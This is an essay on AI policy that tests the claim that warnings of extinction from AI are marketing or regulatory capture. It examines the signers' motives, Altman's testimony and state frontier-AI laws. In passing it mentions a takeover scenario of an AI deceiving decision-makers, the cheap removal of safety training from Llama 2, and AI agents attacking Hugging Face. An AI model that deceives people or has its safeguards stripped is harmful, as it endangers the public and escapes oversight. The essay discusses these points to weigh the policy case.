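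A later post in *Posts about ai* raises another difficulty for the marketing theory. In it, Jarvis mocked Altman for asserting that AI would "dwarf" what people could do with steam engines or electricity, and for promising universal prosperity. Jarvis saw the same hubris in these claims as in the warnings. He may well be right, but if so, a company can boast of its machine's power without mentioning extinction, and doing so alarms fewer legislators.

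### Signers with nothing to sell

The extinction statement's academic signers fit the marketing theory worst. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto were not raising money for a chatbot. Hinton gave up his job at Google, although at 75 this was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger researcher. The *Science* paper also had mostly academic authors, so it is strange to attribute "the machine I build" and "invest in me" to them.

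Some professors surely gain attention and standing, and one could widen the theory to include those benefits. But anyone who argues publicly about AI can gain attention, including people who attack the doomsters in books and podcasts, so this doesn't show who is insincere.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept them. Sincere belief can explain his refusal, but marketing can't. Jarvis could count that belief as evidence of the cult, but he would then have to give up the idea that the fear is "pure marketing".

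Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, 21 from interviews and the rest from short online forms. The interviewees read and approved how their paper represented them.

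According to Struckman and Kupiec, almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the market. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

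They often worried about problems that Jarvis accused doomsters of neglecting, such as misinformation, job losses, scams, the concentration of power, and the poor pay of workers who label data and moderate content. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that companies gave traumatized moderators no psychological support. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, said that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build it.

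The sample is small, and people who wanted to explain themselves were probably more likely to reply. The interviews also took place after weeks of criticism of the letter, when signers might have preferred to sound moderate, and anyone who had signed to attract investment would be unlikely to admit it to a student. Still, it would be surprising if people like Vardi and Winfield secretly believed in a machine apocalypse or were promoting the idea for profit.

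The study supports Jarvis in one respect. If many expert signers did not share the letter's most dramatic fears, a reporter who treated every signature as an endorsement of those fears was being credulous. But the finding doesn't apply to the extinction statement. That statement was a single sentence about extinction, so nobody could sign it for the sake of other parts, as Vardi could with the long letter.

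### Musk, and why the labs kept building

Jarvis had the strongest grounds for suspecting Musk, whom he called "the worst of them". Musk incorporated xAI, which would compete with OpenAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, less than three weeks before the pause letter appeared with his signature. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while xAI hired staff and bought chips.

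But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, eight years before he had a rival lab. He could have believed the warning and also liked what a pause would do to OpenAI. Even if his motives were bad, the other signers didn't necessarily share them.

It is harder to explain why executives who signed the statement, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, kept building AI if they thought their work might contribute to human extinction. The usual answer, which the pause letter's drafters gave, is that no lab wanted to stop alone. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had worked at OpenAI, also blamed competition when he spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, and traced it to money, market forces and "incentives toward power." Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would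 not let a group of ethicists get in the way.

Google is an example of this pattern. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported on Pichai's reluctance in March 2023. Two months later Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab, signed the extinction statement.

I find the competition argument plausible but suspiciously convenient, since it lets each lab do what it would do if it didn't believe the warning. The argument can be tested, though, because a lab that wants to stop and continues only because it fears its rivals should welcome a law that stops them all at once.

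### Motives and truth

Even if Jarvis were right about the motives of every executive who signed, AI might still be dangerous. A company that sells flood insurance has a reason to emphasize the risk of floods, but that doesn't change how likely a flood is.

Motives do affect how much a warning should persuade anyone who has only the speaker's word for it. The warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be likelier to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. If an executive would warn of extinction either way, because it sells, the warning gives you no reason to change your opinion. If a professor would be, say, five times as likely to warn if the danger were real, someone who had put the risk at 2% should raise that to about 9%. So a bad motive can reduce a warning's value as evidence to zero, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The 350 signatures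 also shouldn't be counted as independent warnings, because the signers had read the same papers and talked to one another.

Jarvis's attack on motives is more relevant to the extinction statement than to most warnings, because the signers gave no argument in it and readers had little to judge it by except who had signed it. The *Science* paper does give reasons, and a critic has to answer them.

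In *Demote the doomsters*, Jarvis did answer some of the arguments. One was that an AI might "gain human trust, acquire resources, and influence key decision-makers". Jarvis saw in this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are easier to manipulate than oneself, along with an old and discredited theory that media inject ideas straight into a passive audience. His objection should lower anyone's confidence that a chatbot could persuade a whole country, but the scenario only requires an AI to deceive some well-placed people, as ordinary fraudsters do every day.

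Other critics also asked for evidence, and their questions are equally good whatever the signers' motives. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* criticizes Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media, for comparing AI to nuclear power without showing that the comparison held. A critic in RealClearWorld asks what the AI apocalypse would look like in concrete terms.

The same skepticism about motives has to apply to people who say there is nothing to fear. Huang sells the chips used to run AI. LeCun, whose view of AI safety Jarvis praised as "more mature", now runs AMI Labs, which is developing the kind of AI he says will be safer.

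## Who would gain from the proposed rules

In *Demote the doomsters*, a 2024 post in *Posts about ai*, Jarvis's imaginary AI maker ends his boast with "let me write the laws that will govern what I do". Jarvis is accusing people who warn of doom of wanting new rules that they would draft themselves, a more specific accusation than seeking attention or money.

Jarvis seems to have developed the accusation after both warnings. His short posts about them don't mention regulation. On 1 June 2023, two days after the extinction statement, the top post on his blog was *Trafficking in traffic* (2023), his review of a book about BuzzFeed and Gawker, and the blog had no post about either warning. He could have raised the accusation on his podcast. The notes for TWiT's *It's Pronounced Papyri* (2023) list Sam Altman's call for AI regulation as a topic but don't record the hosts' opinions. Jarvis put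 an early version in writing in his November 2023 essay, where he mocked the idea that AI could destroy humankind "unless we listen to its creators".

### How rules can protect big companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. In a well-known example from 1971, the economist George Stigler wrote that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

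Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs. Suppose that obeying a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $10 million loses all of it. The big company might support such a rule, even though it has to pay, because the rule hurts smaller competitors more.

Jarvis's most detailed account of capture blames newspaper publishers. In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, included in *Posts about artificial intelligence*, he opposed making AI developers get permission for all the copyrighted text they train on, which he thought would raise "the barrier to entry for new and open-source competitors". In his Senate testimony the following January, he warned that publishers would try to extend copyright to AI companies as they had tried with search engines and social networks. Canada had already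 passed a law making Google and Facebook negotiate over payment for news links. Google agreed to pay about $75 million, but Meta took the links down. According to Jarvis, Canadian publishers then lost up to a third of their traffic while Facebook lost none.

Jarvis's argument about costs applies to licenses to use someone's text as well as to the government licenses to build models that Altman proposed. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a deal to use News Corp's articles, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. No university lab could pay that. OpenAI might therefore gain an advantage over smaller rivals from a copyright rule that it opposed, so showing that a company would gain from a rule doesn't show that the company pushed for it.

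Jarvis makes a similar argument about liability. In *Demote the doomsters*, he wrote that holding developers responsible for everything people do with their models "further empowers the already rich companies that can afford liability insurance". This is plausible if the law requires insurance. Without such a requirement, liability may weigh more heavily on rich companies, because a court can collect a billion dollars from Google but not from a startup with two million in the bank.

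Jarvis's argument is stronger for open models. A free model that is good enough for most customers limits what OpenAI can charge, so a ban on open models would remove a competitor. Such a ban seemed a real possibility in 2023. Andrew Ng told the San Francisco conference that he couldn't believe how hard he was having to work to convince governments not to outlaw open source. In the end, the European Union's AI Act exempted open models from several duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk.

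### What the two warnings asked for

The accusation doesn't fit the pause letter well. The letter's proposals for liability, audits and oversight of large pools of computing power would have burdened the leading labs first. The pause itself would have hurt OpenAI the most, because competitors could have kept training until they matched GPT-4 while OpenAI paused. A market leader seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for that, and OpenAI's leaders didn't sign the letter.

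Jarvis could object, though, to the letter's proposal that the labs write shared safety protocols together with independent experts. The labs would then have helped to draft the standards that auditors applied to them, and later entrants would have had to meet those standards too. Governments often consult an industry for its expertise, which gives companies an opening to shape the rules in their own favor.

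The extinction statement proposed no rules, so the accusation depends on what its signers asked for elsewhere. But politicians who agree that something is a global priority will want to know what to do about it, and the heads of the labs were well placed to advise them, as Altman had already begun to do.

### Altman's testimony

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. In his opening remarks (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), he said that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Under questioning, he proposed an agency that could grant licenses and take them away. He added that new laws should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers working at a smaller scale.

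That exemption answers part of Jarvis's concern, but it protects small companies only while their models are weak. A startup trying to overtake OpenAI would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI would need one too, but it would already have the lawyers, the test results and a working relationship with the agency. Licensing could therefore entrench the leading labs even if Altman proposed it in good faith.

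The senators were deferential to Altman. WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark* includes a clip of John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asking whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The journalist Will Oremus jokingly asked whether it was still regulatory capture when "they just hand you the keys". Kennedy had raised the idea, however, and Altman turned the job down.

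Jarvis saw similar deference when he testified before the same subcommittee in January 2024. He described Congress as an echo chamber in which lobbyists and legislators agree about the laws "they write and promote together". The lobbyists at that hearing worked for newspapers, magazines and broadcasters.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Her position is closer to Jarvis's view that laws mostly regulate people's behavior. But IBM sells AI to other businesses, and rules about uses would put much of the burden on those customers. If self-interest discredits Altman's proposal, it should discredit Montgomery's too.

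### Concentrated power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful version of Jarvis's later argument on the day the extinction statement came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used their control of it to gain power and wealth. They said the industry leaders who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and had proposed rules that "would further cement their power". They did not specify the rules, but Altman's licensing plan was the obvious candidate.

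They also thought that people misusing AI would become dangerous much sooner than AI acting on its own. If the signers really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to national governments. If the signers thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms should come first.

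A defender of the statement answered within days. The defender conceded that any response to the risk of extinction might create winners and losers, but argued that people can recover from inequality and concentrated power, unlike extinction. Some of the executives had also worried about AI long before they had a market to protect. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had discussed the danger in his doctoral thesis. The defender also made the common argument that no lab could usefully stop alone, and suggested that governments coordinate through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

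Legg's thesis is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't resolve the worry about power, because a sincere person can still propose a rule that entrenches his own company. It also isn't obvious that people could always recover from concentrated power, since a government with AI that could watch and police everyone might be impossible to remove.

Lazar and colleagues' argument about misuse also creates a problem for Jarvis. If the nearer danger comes from people with powerful AI, that is a reason to limit who can get the most powerful models, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer control who gets it.

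### What companies did about actual laws

The companies' later lobbying is better evidence of what they wanted than a Senate hearing where no bill was up for a vote. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train and allowed the state to sue developers over serious harm. The bill did not require a license, but OpenAI opposed it a year after its chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

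Three states have since passed narrower laws:

- **California's SB 53**, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.
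- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a license or bans open models. The thresholds also address Jarvis's worry about small companies fairly well. Most startups and university labs will never train a model large enough to be affected. In California, a startup that trains one can still avoid the heaviest duties until it earns $500 million a year. It can therefore compete before paying for full compliance, which Altman's capability threshold would not have guaranteed. But a small company could also release a dangerous model with less oversight.

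Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, while trade groups for large technology companies opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal rules.

The fight over the RAISE Act was rougher. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the act's sponsor, state legislator Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it.

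Self-interest could explain Anthropic's behavior. The company had already published a safety framework, so the California law required little new work from it and made its large rivals publish frameworks too. But the law couldn't shut out small competitors, because it mostly exempts them.

OpenAI's behavior is less consistent with a plan to use regulation to keep out competitors. The company tended to ask for strict rules on future systems and to resist rules on present ones. In June 2023 Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the previous year not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous".

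The labs say they keep building because they fear their rivals. The three state laws test that claim only weakly, since none of them would make anyone stop building. Even so, Anthropic did better on that test than OpenAI.

"Let me write the laws" could also mean that companies want to write weak ones. The lobbying record supports this reading much better than it supports the idea that they wanted heavy rules to crush small competitors. But the remedy for weak laws would be stricter ones, and Jarvis is wary of those.

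### Jarvis's alternative

Jarvis would start with openness. In *Artificial General Bullshit*, reproduced in *Journalism and AI*, he argued that open models would compete with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, help researchers and countries that couldn't otherwise afford the technology, and make it easier to audit whether developers were following the rules. He also wants training data held in public commons, and praised Norwegian media companies for offering their articles to help build a Norwegian language model. He was delighted to learn that his own books were in a data set used to train AI.

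Jarvis acknowledged the fear that bad actors would get around the guardrails on open models such as Meta's LLaMA, but he argued that guardrails have limited value anyway. By 2024 he was calling the search for failsafe guardrails "futile".

Even imperfect guardrails are useful, and they are easy to remove from an open model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a flaw or cut off an abuser, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The added competition from open models was probably worth these risks when models were as limited as those of 2023. The risks become less acceptable as open models get better at things like hacking.

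Jarvis's view of liability has shifted slightly. In November 2023 he thought it "unrealistic" to hold model makers responsible for everything anyone did with their models, but possibly unfair to blame users who didn't know the technology could mislead them. Two months later he wrote that responsibility "generally lies with the user", except when companies mislead people about a product. For example, Google had placed its chatbot Bard next to its search engine, so Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, might reasonably have trusted Bard's bogus legal citations as if they were search results. Jarvis also told the Senate that he opposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

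Jarvis's precedent for holding users liable is the history of print, in which liability passed from printers to booksellers and finally to authors. But unlike an author, someone who asks a chatbot a question does not choose the words of the answer, and the company that trained the chatbot has far more influence over them. User liability also fails when there is no user to blame, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

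In his testimony, Jarvis asked the government to base decisions affecting internet rights on "rational proof of harms", not on moral panic or protectionism. He had told the Copyright Office, "It is too soon. Too little is known." Waiting for proof is sensible in copyright, where a court can award damages afterward, but it is a bad rule for irreversible harms.

AI companies also hold much of the information needed for proof. Jarvis complained that they had rushed products to market "without sufficient research about impact and harm". Incident reports and published safety frameworks would give lawmakers some of the evidence he wants them to use, so he has good reason to support laws like California's.

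Finally, Jarvis wants a larger role for the humanities and social sciences, because they study the people who will use and misuse AI. He prefers continuing discussion to "principles or statutes chiseled permanently on tablets". Bringing in people with no stake in AI companies would help guard against capture. But discussion doesn't bind companies, and several of the scholars he wants reporters to quote favor firmer rules than he does.

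Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell responded to the pause letter by calling for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data. They also wanted companies that build AI systems to be accountable for what the systems produce, while Jarvis puts most of the responsibility on users. Gary Marcus, whom Jarvis calls a "voice of sanity", told the Senate in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. At the same hearing, Marcus warned about regulatory capture, in which rules keep out small companies and achieve little else. He wanted independent scientists involved so that the companies would not set the terms themselves.
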